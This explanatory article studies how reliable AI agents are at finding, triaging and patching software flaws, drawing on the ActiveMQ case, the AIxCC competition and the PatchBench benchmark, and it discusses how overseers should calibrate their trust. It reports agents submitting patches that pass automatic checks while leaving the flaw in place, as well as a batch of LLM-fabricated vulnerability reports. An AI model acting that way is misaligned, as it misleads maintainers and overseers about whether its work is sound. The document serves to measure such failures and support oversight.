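# Uneven reliability across the stages of AI agent workflows, and how overseers decide what to trust

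## Stages, success rates and trust

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps. The model plans, calls tools such as a code editor or a test runner, reads the results and decides what to do next. Much of the work people give agents is a pipeline, a series of stages that each work on the output of the one before. Agents are often much better at some stages than at others. An overseer is the person or team who decides which of the agent's outputs to accept, check or reject. Overseers usually have time to check only some outputs, so they need to know which stage a given success rate belongs to.

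Software security has the best-documented pipelines of this kind. Security teams look for flaws in programs (detection), decide whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is (triage), and change the program to remove the flaw without breaking anything else (remediation). *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) counted 52 papers on agents that discover flaws, 19 on remediation and 9 on triage. It found that research concentrates on stages where an agent gets immediate feedback. Remediation is one of these stages because a test suite can quickly check any fix, although a fix can pass its tests and still be wrong.

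### One flaw from discovery to release

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, lists six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation (triage), remediation, public awareness and deployment. A finder discovers the flaw, the vendor validates the report and writes the fix, and whoever runs the software has to install the fix.

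A flaw in Apache ActiveMQ went through all six stages in the spring of 2026. ActiveMQ is a message broker, software that carries messages between other programs, and is used by banks, hospitals and governments. Naveen Sunkavally, a researcher at the security company Horizon3.ai, asked Anthropic's model Claude to look for weaknesses in the source code. In ten minutes, Claude found a way to make the broker load a configuration file from an attacker's server and run the attacker's commands. The flaw had been in the code for 13 years. Sunkavally (2026), in *10 Minutes with Claude*, estimated that the same search would probably have taken him a week by hand. He had set up a running target on which Claude could validate its findings. An input that triggers a flaw, and so shows that it exists, is called a proof of concept.

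Horizon3.ai reported the flaw on 22 March. According to the company's *Apache ActiveMQ Classic Code Injection*, Apache acknowledged the report four days later, released a fixed version on 30 March and published its advisory on 6 April. Server operators were slower to install the fix. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Apache ActiveMQ security advisory (AV26-330)* (2026) records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited on 16 April, and SC Media reported that Asia alone still had nearly 3,000 vulnerable servers.

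The fix turned out to be incomplete. Apache had blocked a dangerous type of connection, but an attacker could request a harmless-looking type and have a remote server return the blocked one. NVD's *CVE-2026-40466*, an entry of 24 April in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes this bypass and points users to a second fix. By 1 June there was another bypass, which required a third fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-45505* describes how a slightly different way of writing the address got past the check. Other ActiveMQ repairs were also incomplete. Apache ActiveMQ's *Security Advisories* include an unrelated entry titled "Missing fix for CVE-2025-66168", and Sunkavally traces the original weakness to an earlier repair that restricted most of the management interface but left ActiveMQ's own operations open.

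The case shows that a flaw can be hard to get rid of even when it is quick to find. It doesn't measure how well agents write patches, because Apache, rather than the agent that found the flaw, released these fixes.

At discovery, an agent can miss a flaw or bury the serious ones under trivia. Sunkavally writes that much of what Claude finds is interesting but not worth reporting. Triage fails when someone accepts a flaw that does not exist. In July 2026, an account on the code-hosting site GitHub published a batch of alarming reports about SQLite, a database program, and NVD rated several of them critical. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, checked them against the real code. Some named functions that did not exist in that version, one cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines, and none of the proofs of concept caused a crash. Of the account's 55 advisories, 54 were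 fabrications, which Berger attributes to a language model. They got into the vulnerability databases because no step in the process requires anyone to reproduce the flaw.

Even a working proof-of-concept attack can mislead when it is later used to test a fix. If the test environment breaks, the attack fails, which looks the same as a successful fix. The repair system in *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies each attack as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and does not count an inconclusive run as evidence of a repair.

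### Measuring detection and repair

Measuring how well an agent detects flaws takes two numbers. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the agent reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an agent files 120 reports, of which 86 describe real and distinct flaws. Its recall is 86% and its precision is 86 out of 120, or about 72%. Low recall leaves flaws in place, while low precision takes up triagers' time. The account behind the SQLite reports had a precision below 2%. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a complete list of the flaws, which nobody has outside a benchmark.

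For remediation, the important distinction is between plausible and correct patches. A plausible patch passes the evaluator's checks. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes the usual three: compile the patched program, rerun the proof of concept, and run the program's existing tests. A correct patch removes the cause of the flaw and keeps the program's intended behaviour. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a patch that is plausible but not correct. An agent had to repair code that built a system command from an outside user's text, which lets the user insert commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless text. The agents in that study ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so its failure rates are weak evidence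 about current models. But the same patch would pass a suite of harmless inputs whoever wrote it.

Good programmers make subtler versions of this mistake. In 2016 the maintainers of plexus-utils, a Java library, fixed a flaw that let a crafted archive write files outside the folder meant for its contents. Their check only tested whether the path of each new file began with the same characters as the path of the permitted folder. Files could therefore still land in a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL", because its name begins with "target". The maintainers closed that gap in 2025. Iranmanesh and colleagues, who describe this case, looked for similar gaps in patches written by agents. For 101 known flaws, one agent wrote a patch and another attacked the patched program. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a new working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. The patches in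 the other 59% may still be flawed, because the attacker had a limited budget and could have missed something.

Checks can also reject correct work. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a set of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed in their code from the developers' fix. An evaluator who required a match with that fix would have rejected those 45.

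Agents can also state how confident they are in an output. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the patches it rates at 80% are correct. Calibration error measures the mismatch as a single number. An agent that is well calibrated on the flaws it finds may not be well calibrated on the patches it writes.

### Multiplying the stages

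A conditional success rate is the share of cases in which a stage succeeds, counting only the cases that reached it in good order. The end-to-end rate is the share of all cases in which every stage succeeds. Elementary probability connects them:

end-to-end rate = P(found) × P(plausible patch, given found) × P(correct, given plausible patch)

Take an invented program with 100 flaws and an agent with the following rates.

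| Stage | Conditional success rate | Flaws left of the original 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds the flaw | 86% | 86 |
| Agent writes a plausible patch | 90% | about 77 |
| The plausible patch is correct | 60% | about 46 |

The team's records show about 77 flaws as closed, but about 31 of those are still open and about 46 are fixed. The agent never found another 14, and it found about 9 more but produced no patch that passed. Those 9 are the least worrying of the failures because they are still recorded as open.

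Suppose the overseer has heard that the agent is "86% accurate", which is true of its finding stage, and applies the figure to its patches. She expects about 66 of the 77 patches to be good and 11 to be bad, but 31 are bad, nearly three times as many as she expected.

The same data also yield several accurate "fix rates". The agent correctly fixes 60% of the flaws for which it has a plausible patch, 54% of those it found and 46% of all that exist. Counting every plausible patch as a fix raises the last two rates to 90% and 77%. Wu and colleagues decline to pool results across studies because a rate among patches that have already passed some tests has a different denominator from a rate among all tasks.

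Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives the exact overall rate only if each rate is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. People often use stand-alone scores instead, which treats the steps as independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the familiar example: an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. The paper presents this only as a baseline, because agents sometimes recover from errors and one error can make the next more likely.

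The shortcut of multiplying success rates can be far off. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of dependent tasks, GPT-5.5 passed single tasks 94.9% of the time on average, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for chains of 20. The measured rate was 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from lenient grading, because a chain does not have to pass every intermediate check again, and part appears to be real competence. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports instead that long runs fail more often than a constant error rate would predict, because agents seldom notice and undo an early mistake. These findings can both be right about different agents and grading rules, so nobody can tell in advance whether the shortcut will give too high or too low an estimate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states formally that a bound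 on errors that holds on average for stand-alone inputs need not hold for inputs that earlier stages produced. For example, an agent might patch fewer flaws when it works from its own muddled description than from an expert's, or it might patch more if the flaws it finds are the easy ones.

A good final result does not prove that every stage went well. In *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific image-processing tasks, Claude 4.6 Opus completed 44.8% of tasks when its plan was correct and 14.3% when it was wrong. The groups are small (28 tasks had a wrong plan, and four of those succeeded), but a wrong plan clearly made success less likely without ruling it out. Multiplying the stages' conditional success rates leaves out successes that follow a failed stage.

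### Trust and reliance

The overseer who applied 86% to the patches held a mistaken attitude, which does damage when she acts on it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's influential review of how people use automatic systems, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty, and reliance is a behaviour. With agents, reliance means accepting an output without checking it. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's abilities, which differs from the calibration of an agent's stated confidence. Their term functional specificity is more useful here. It means the degree to which someone's trust distinguishes between the separate functions of a system, so an overseer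 with a single level of trust for the whole agent has no functional specificity.

How much people rely on an AI system can differ from how much they trust it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students trusted human instructors more than AI but turned to AI more often because asking it was socially easier. Similarly, a security team might doubt an agent's patches but merge them anyway because it is short of time.

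*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. If the overseer in the example accepts all 77 patches, she over-relies 31 times, and if she rejects them all, she under-relies 46 times. Neither policy works well, so she needs a way to tell correct patches from incorrect ones. Of the 22 experiments the paper reviews, 20 used novices, so the findings may carry over poorly to professional engineers.

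### Unreliable, slow, or hard to measure

A stage can look weak for three quite different reasons. It is unreliable if many of its finished outputs are wrong, like the 31 bad patches. It is slow if its outputs are good but few of them are finished. ActiveMQ's users were slow to install the first fix, and that was a separate problem from the gap in the fix itself. The May 2026 update from Project Glasswing, an effort to secure open-source software, describes a slow stage when it says that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch flaws, no longer on how quickly they can find them. (1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* quotes the passage.)

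Slowness is easy to mistake for unreliability. If a programme reports 1,000 real flaws and 100 completed fixes, the 10% is the share of flaws fixed so far, not the success rate of the patches. All 100 fixes may be correct, and the other 900 flaws may be waiting for a maintainer to read the report. More staff would help clear a backlog, but they would do little about an agent that writes bad patches unless they checked its work.

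A stage is hard to measure when the available checks cannot separate good outputs from bad ones. This is often true of patching. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) tested a repair system called Kumushi on 178 flaws in C and C++ programs. Human experts preferred its patches to those of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by a margin of 20%, but the automatic checks did not detect that difference. In the invented example, the 60% figure could be calculated only because somebody could tell correct patches from ones that merely looked correct. Otherwise, the records would show 77 flaws closed whether 46 or 70 of the patches were correct.

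## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: finding flaws, proving them and fixing them

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a health research agency. The organisers planted the flaws themselves so they could calculate recall. They scored finding, fixing and triage separately. The teams found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%. Fixing was not much less successful than finding, but failed fixes were harder to notice. The detailed results therefore only partly support the conclusion that AI systems are good at finding flaws and bad at fixing them.

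### The final and its scoring

Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each submitted a finished system and could not intervene during the contest, which lasted about 143 hours. The fullest analysis of the results is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. Several of its authors belonged to Team Atlanta, which won, and others worked for the organisers, so they had very good access to the data but also a stake in the competition's reputation.

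Each system had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The scored tasks used 24 real open-source programs, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs. They wrote most of these by hand, based on old flaws, so that a language model could not reproduce the answer from its training data. For 30 of the flaws, the system received a recent change to the program and had to find the flaw in it. The other 33 could be anywhere in the program.

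In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), on daniel.haxx.se, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, described the flaws planted in his program. In one, new code copied part of a web server's reply into a 64-byte space without checking its length. Others were in invented protocols, including one named "totallyfineprotocl". Stenberg thought these flaws were fairly straightforward and that many current tools could find them, but he had not looked closely at the flaws in other programs.

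All seven systems searched for flaws partly by fuzzing, an automated method that does not need a language model. A fuzzer starts with sample inputs, changes them at random and runs the program on each variant. It keeps variants that reach code no earlier input reached and changes them further. Monitoring code inside the program crashes it when it does something forbidden, such as reading memory out of bounds. The input that caused the crash serves as a proof of concept. Six teams had language models write starting inputs for the fuzzer, and five built agents that studied the code and tried to write a crashing input directly.

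A system could submit four kinds of output. DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide V2* (2025) sets the maximum points for each, listed below.

| Output | Points | What the system had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | 2 | Supply an input that reliably crashes the program |
| Patch | 6 | Remove a planted flaw and pass the functionality tests |
| Verdict on an alarm | 1 | Decide whether a warning from a code-scanning tool describes a real flaw |
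| Grouping | 7 | Link the proof, patch and alarm that belong to the same flaw |

Proofs, patches and verdicts lost up to half their value as time passed, and teams lost points for wrong groupings. The organisers weighted each output by how much developer time it would save. A patch was worth three times as much as a proof because it solves the problem instead of only demonstrating it. A complete and correct grouping could earn slightly more than a patch because it saves the most triage work.

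The organisers tested each patch against the proofs of all seven teams. A rival's proof may reach the flaw by a route the patch leaves open. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), by the second-placed team, points out that a team could lower its competitors' accuracy by breaking their patches this way. Pooling the proofs also corrected an unfairness in the semifinal, where a team had to prove a flaw itself before it could score for patching it. That rule had held back systems that were good at patching but poor at discovery.

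The rules also banned patches that merely hid a flaw. For example, a program that releases the same piece of memory twice can crash, and a system could prevent this by deleting every instruction that releases memory. DARPA ruled out such fixes as unrealistic. According to *PatchIsland*, the organisers reviewed the submitted patches by hand after the contest. A patch in the final therefore had to do more than pass the usual three automatic checks.

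The scoring formula multiplied each team's score on a challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. Accuracy of 90% lowered the score by only 0.01%, and accuracy of 50% lowered it by about 6%. A team could therefore submit many doubtful patches with little penalty, which matters for interpreting the accuracy figures below.

### Found and patched

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 of those, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of the ones they found. At one point, the announcement mistakenly gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched.

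Press reports from the time give lower figures. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, for instance, reports that 77% of the planted flaws were found and 61% were patched. These percentages match the award-ceremony slides by the programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, which divide the same counts, 54 found and 43 patched, by a total of 70. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, but this does not affect the conditional rate, which is calculated without the total.

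The share of all flaws that teams patched rose from 25% in the 2024 semifinal to 68% in the final, mostly because they found more of the flaws. In the semifinal, the teams found 22 of 59 flaws and patched 15, or 68% of those they found. In the final, they patched 80% of those they found. The two rounds used different programs and rules, so the comparison is rough.

Patching was not slow either. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal.

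All these totals combine the results of seven systems. A flaw counts as found if any team proved it, and as patched if any team fixed it. Someone using only one system should expect fewer flaws to be found and patched.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, but counts of them differ. When DARPA announced the winners, it reported 18 flaws and 11 patches. This count was provisional because the flaws were still being confirmed and reported to maintainers. All 11 patches were for Java programs, and the teams patched none of the six flaws in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, of which the teams had patched 12. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports 27, all of which outside engineers reproduced.

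The patched share of real flaws is 61% by DARPA's count and 48% by Zhang and colleagues' count, both well below the 80% for planted flaws. Real flaws may be harder to fix than planted ones, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Someone also has to decide whether a proven crash matters, and some of the 27 did not count as security flaws. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect any type of error when it processes a file, so they do not treat an input that merely causes an error as a vulnerability.

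### Passing patches that were wrong

The seven systems all wrote patches in roughly the same way. Some began with a separate analysis of the flaw's cause. A language model then read the crash report, searched the code and wrote a patch. The system compiled the patched program and reran the proof, and all but one system also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model received the error output and tried again. Before submitting a patch that passed, the system tried to check that it didn't duplicate an earlier one. The retries stopped once the checks passed, so the resulting patches were plausible but not necessarily correct.

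To see how often such patches are correct, Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler agents in the laboratory: MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent taken from Team Atlanta's system, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers gave the agents a working proof for each of the 63 flaws, so the agents did not have to find the flaws themselves. Each agent had three runs per flaw. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed every automatic check.

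| Agent | Passed every automatic check | Rejected by hand | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

MultiRetrieval did better on the automatic checks but produced two fewer correct patches. Anyone who compared the agents by pass rate would have chosen the wrong one, although a difference of two patches is small.

The reviewers found five kinds of error. Some patches addressed the wrong cause. For example, when a program was stuck in an infinite loop, agents capped the number of repetitions without fixing the fault that kept the loop going. Other patches were incomplete. The networking library mongoose combines its source files into one file for compilation, but its crash reports refer to the original files. Agents patched the files in the report and missed the combined one.

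Patches could also stop the crash but change what the program normally does. One patch for the image library libavif produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels that each pixel's colour depends on. Another, for an archive library, turned relative links into absolute ones when it only had to check that they did not lead outside the permitted folder. Some patches introduced new bugs. In the network proxy shadowsocks, an extra "break" instruction prevented part of the encoding code from ever running.

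Other mistakes came from a lack of specialist knowledge. Wireshark handles both the length stated in a network packet and a length it has verified. An attacker controls the stated length, so a safe patch must not rely on it, but agents confused the two. The resulting patches look reasonable to a reader who does not know the difference, which suggests that a reviewer may need to know the program as well as the programming language.

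A Georgia Tech news item about the study (2026) reports that "38% to 46%" of AI-generated patches were wrong, but that range covers only the two laboratory agents on the 2025 model. Newer agents do better. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a test of ten combinations of models and agent programs from early 2026 on the same 63 flaws. The best combinations correctly patched about 45, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test, and about 20% of their passing patches were wrong. The weakest combination correctly patched about 36, and about 40% of its passing patches were wrong.

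The newer agents still made the same types of mistake. Of 145 wrong patches that Team Atlanta examined, 55 altered or broke normal behaviour and 38 treated the symptom instead of the cause. One planted flaw was a variant of a well-known weakness in the logging library Log4j, which let an attacker trigger lookups on remote servers. The correct fix was to turn the lookups off, but many agents kept them on for approved protocols. Reviewers disagreed about four patches, so even the hand-checked figures involve some judgement.

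### Accuracy by team

The finalists' accuracy varied far more than the laboratory agents' did. Zhang and colleagues report each team's number of submissions, excluding duplicates, and the percentage that were correct. The table converts these percentages into counts.

| Team | Final score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Patch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | 84% |
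| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | 79% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 33% |

Two of the seven teams, Theori and Fuzzing Brain, account for most of the gap between proof and patch accuracy. Across all seven teams, 84% of proofs and 49% of patches were correct. Without those two, which submitted 123 of the 202 patches, the figures are 93% for proofs and 82% for patches. The overall figures are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that patching is the unreliable stage.

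Theori and Fuzzing Brain sent bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues think this probably happened because the systems generated patches in parallel and did not filter out repeats well enough. Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse also sometimes submitted patches for flaws they had not proved, and these three teams have the lowest patch accuracy. Those patches missed one of the main checks, which is to rerun the proof, but the data do not show how many of the errors came from missing it.

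The tactic was defensible in the competition, where Theori got 20 patches right to Shellphish's 11 and finished well ahead. But Theori would have finished second without the accuracy penalty, which took away 16.3 points and left it 8.7 behind Trail of Bits. The tactic is less appealing for a maintainer who has to read the patches, because 43 of Theori's 63 were bad, while all 11 of Shellphish's were right.

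Shellphish's agent may well have written wrong patches despite its perfect record. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and discarded patches that failed, and the few it submitted may have been for easier flaws. The more accurate systems tested patches against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model criticise the patch. No study has switched these checks off one at a time to measure how much each contributed.

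Zhang and colleagues compare the error rates of Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits (16% to 21%) with those of the laboratory agents (38% to 46%). The tests differed, because the laboratory agents attempted all 63 flaws, whereas the finalists submitted patches only for flaws that their systems had found or flagged as possible and seemed able to fix.

### Judging alarms and grouping results

Triage was a small part of the final. The organisers sent out 13 alarms in the format that code-scanning tools use, of which eight described real flaws. Some systems accepted an alarm only if it matched a flaw they had already proved. This method can confirm an alarm but never reject one, since the system may just not have found the proof yet. Trail of Bits used this method and judged one alarm, correctly. Team Atlanta judged eight and got two wrong because it matched its proofs to false alarms.

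Other teams had a language model judge the alarms directly, which allowed them to reject some. 42-b3yond-6ug's system judged 10 of the 13 alarms correctly, and Shellphish's judged 9 correctly. A system that accepted every alarm would have got 8 right. Thirteen alarms are too few to tell whether either system was good at triage.

Grouping went much better, with 91 correct groupings out of 99. Most only paired a patch with the proof that had prompted the system to write it. Of the eight failures, one linked things that did not belong together, and the other seven involved a bad patch. A manager who saw only the grouping scores might have tried to improve the grouping stage, when nearly all its failures came from the patching stage.

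### Was fixing the weaker stage?

The high rate of discovery was only partly due to AI. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the programs with planted flaws and found 34 of the 63. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow a strict format. The organisers had deliberately made several flaws easy to find so that they could use them to test patching and the recognition of duplicates.

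Language models did help find flaws. The teams' systems found 22 that ordinary fuzzing had missed, and 15 of these were in recent code changes, which narrowed the search. Some flaws could be reached only through a valid PDF form or compressed data, which random changes to an input rarely produce. A language model can work out the format from the source code and write a suitable input.

Simple methods were about equally successful at both stages. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 flaws, and the two laboratory agents, which had a proof for every flaw, correctly patched 33 and 31. This is evidence against the idea that these flaws were easy to find and hard to fix, but the counts come from different tools, so they can't establish that finding and fixing are equally hard.

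The teams left 20 flaws unpatched, including nine that no team had found. The conditional rate of 80% excludes those nine, but the 68% rate counts them as patching failures. Zhang and colleagues also found that at least one of their laboratory agents could correctly patch nine of the 20 when it had a proof, though these are not necessarily the same nine. They attribute the teams' failure to patch those flaws mainly to missing proofs, overloaded systems and crashes. In one case, Team Atlanta's system had an agent that could fix a flaw in Wireshark, but the system allowed 30 minutes per flaw and compiling Wireshark used up most of that time.

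Engineering problems like this greatly affected the scores. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably because Wireshark's test programs filled about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches. Its system therefore had 41 correct proofs and only three correct patches, making it the competition's clearest apparent case of an AI that can find flaws but not fix them.

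Every team and both laboratory agents failed to patch the same seven flaws in Java programs, four of which were infinite loops. Patching agents rely heavily on the crash report to locate the cause of a flaw, and a program that merely runs too long gives them very little information. The difficulty therefore lies partly in what the finding stage passes on.

The stages differ most clearly in how easy their failures are to notice. A bad proof fails when someone reruns it, but a bad patch can be harder to catch. In the laboratory, Claude Code did not correctly patch 30 of the 63 flaws, and for 20 of those 30 it produced a patch that passed every automatic check.

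## PatchBench: how many passing patches are correct

Wrong patches that pass every automatic check were a problem before language models wrote code. GenProg, an early repair program, altered faulty code in many ways and kept versions that passed the project's tests. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the 55 defects. For 37, no patch gave the right output on the tests; the patches passed because some tests checked only that the program had exited normally. Of the 110 patches that gave the right output, 104 amounted to deleting code. Qi and colleagues then wrote a repair program that could only delete code, and it correctly fixed three defects, one more than GenProg.

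Agents now write much better patches, but many benchmarks still grade them with one weak test. SEC-bench, for example, reruns a single proof of concept and accepts the patch if the program no longer crashes. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, passes 97.3% of SEC-bench's 300 tasks. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with much stricter checks to measure how many such patches are correct. The same agent stopped the crash in 97.2% of PATCHBENCH's tasks but solved only 59.2% of them.

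### How the tasks and checks work

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 open-source projects in C and C++. The agent receives the program, an input that crashes it, the crash report, and commands to build and run the program. The agent doesn't have to find the flaw, so its score is its success rate at fixing flaws that have already been found.

A crash report includes the call stack, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. An agent can often pass a weak test by editing one of those functions, even if the mistake is somewhere else. Shen and colleagues therefore kept only flaws that the developers had repaired outside those functions. They also dropped a flaw if the call stack at the crash and the call stack when the program first reached the repaired code had more than half of their functions in common. In the remaining tasks, the program goes wrong in one part and crashes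 in another.

The flaws are old and public, so a model may have seen the fixes in training. The researchers therefore moved each flaw into the newest version of the program that could still contain it, then renamed variables, rewrote loops and rearranged the surrounding code until the old fix no longer worked.

They also wrote a reference fix for each task by hand, because developers' own fixes are not always correct. For example, a change recorded as the repair of a memory error in the graphics library Skia only altered how the program read its test inputs, so that the known input no longer caused a crash. Iranmanesh and colleagues also found gaps in official fixes. The projects had later closed 14 of these gaps, including one that they closed nine and a half years after the original repair.

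To grade patches, Shen and colleagues fuzz the vulnerable program twice, for ten minutes each time. The first run stays close to the path of the known crash, and the second explores more widely. They keep the inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not the version with the reference fix, and separately the inputs that are harmless in both. A patch solves the task if it meets all of these conditions:

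- None of the crashing inputs still crashes the patched program.
- The harmless inputs cause no new crashes and produce the same final output as they do with the reference fix.
- The patched program passes every unit test that the reference version passes.

The run that stays close to the known crash found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with 4 for the wider run. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, uses only the wider kind of fuzzing. It also compares the internal state of functions in the patched program with their state in a correctly repaired version. Shen and colleagues object that this comparison can reject a good patch, because two programs can behave identically and still differ in their intermediate values.

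### Crashes stopped and tasks solved

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents, including the systems of the top three teams in DARPA's competition: Atlantis (Team Atlanta), Buttercup (Trail of Bits) and RoboDuck (Theori). On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks, stopped all the related crashes in about 66%, and solved 45.3%. Counting a task as solved whenever the original crash stopped would overstate the agents' success by a factor of 1.83.

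The table's last column, calculated from the other two, gives the chance that a patch passes everything else if it stops the crash. OpenHands is an open-source agent program that can run different models.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Solves the task | Crash-stopping patches that pass every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 61% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 59% |
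| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 58% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% | 53% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% | 52% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 57% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% | 59% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 44% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% | 44% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 54% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 29.6% | 64% |

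The weak test ranks the agents in the wrong order. GPT-5 stopped nearly as many crashes as the leaders but solved slightly fewer tasks than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stopped far fewer crashes. Of the best agent's passing patches, 39% were wrong, close to the 38% that human reviewers found for Claude Code on the competition's flaws, though the models and tasks were different.

RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks, yet its patches that stopped the crash were as likely to be correct as Codex's. RoboDuck lets the model give up when it isn't confident and ends the run when a patch can't be applied. It may simply have finished the easier tasks. Still, a team that wants to fix as many flaws as possible needs the table's column for tasks solved, while an overseer deciding whether to accept a particular patch needs the one for how often crash-stopping patches were correct.

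RoboDuck and Buttercup both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model Codex used to solve 59.2% of tasks. Team Atlanta concluded from its own tests of coding agents that the choice of model matters more than the program around it, but a poor fit between the two can clearly lead an agent to solve far fewer tasks. Buttercup produced no patch on 23.5% of tasks because its search for relevant code failed. Atlantis contains parts designed for weaker models, including one that can change only one function per patch.

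Larger budgets hardly helped. Each agent had $5 per task, except Atlantis, which had $20. When the researchers raised the limit to $25 for three agents, Codex's score rose from 59.2% to 61.5%, and the other two gained about two points or less. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks, almost a third of the benchmark.

### How a patch stops a crash and leaves the flaw

Shen and colleagues explain the problem using a flaw from SEC-bench in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates source code into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. When a call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler passes them one by one, but it packs 15 or more into an array. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to tell which form it has received.

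The flaw was in the compiler. In some assignments, the call carries two values besides the listed arguments, so the compiler should start packing at 13 listed arguments. One line used that threshold, but a later line used 14. A call with 13 listed arguments therefore reached the virtual machine unpacked, with a total count of 15. The virtual machine treated the first argument as the location of an array and read memory outside the permitted range.

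The developers corrected the number in the compiler. The agent instead added a check, where the virtual machine had crashed, that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still produced faulty instructions. Other virtual machine routines read arguments the same way without this check, so a similar assignment to part of an array could still read out of bounds. If the first argument was itself an array, it passed the new check, and the virtual machine unpacked it as if it were the whole list of arguments. The program then gave a wrong answer without crashing, which is harder to notice than the original fault.

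Codex often made repairs like this. In 92 SEC-bench tasks, the developers' fix was outside the functions on the call stack. In 64% of those tasks, Codex edited a function on the call stack and still passed.

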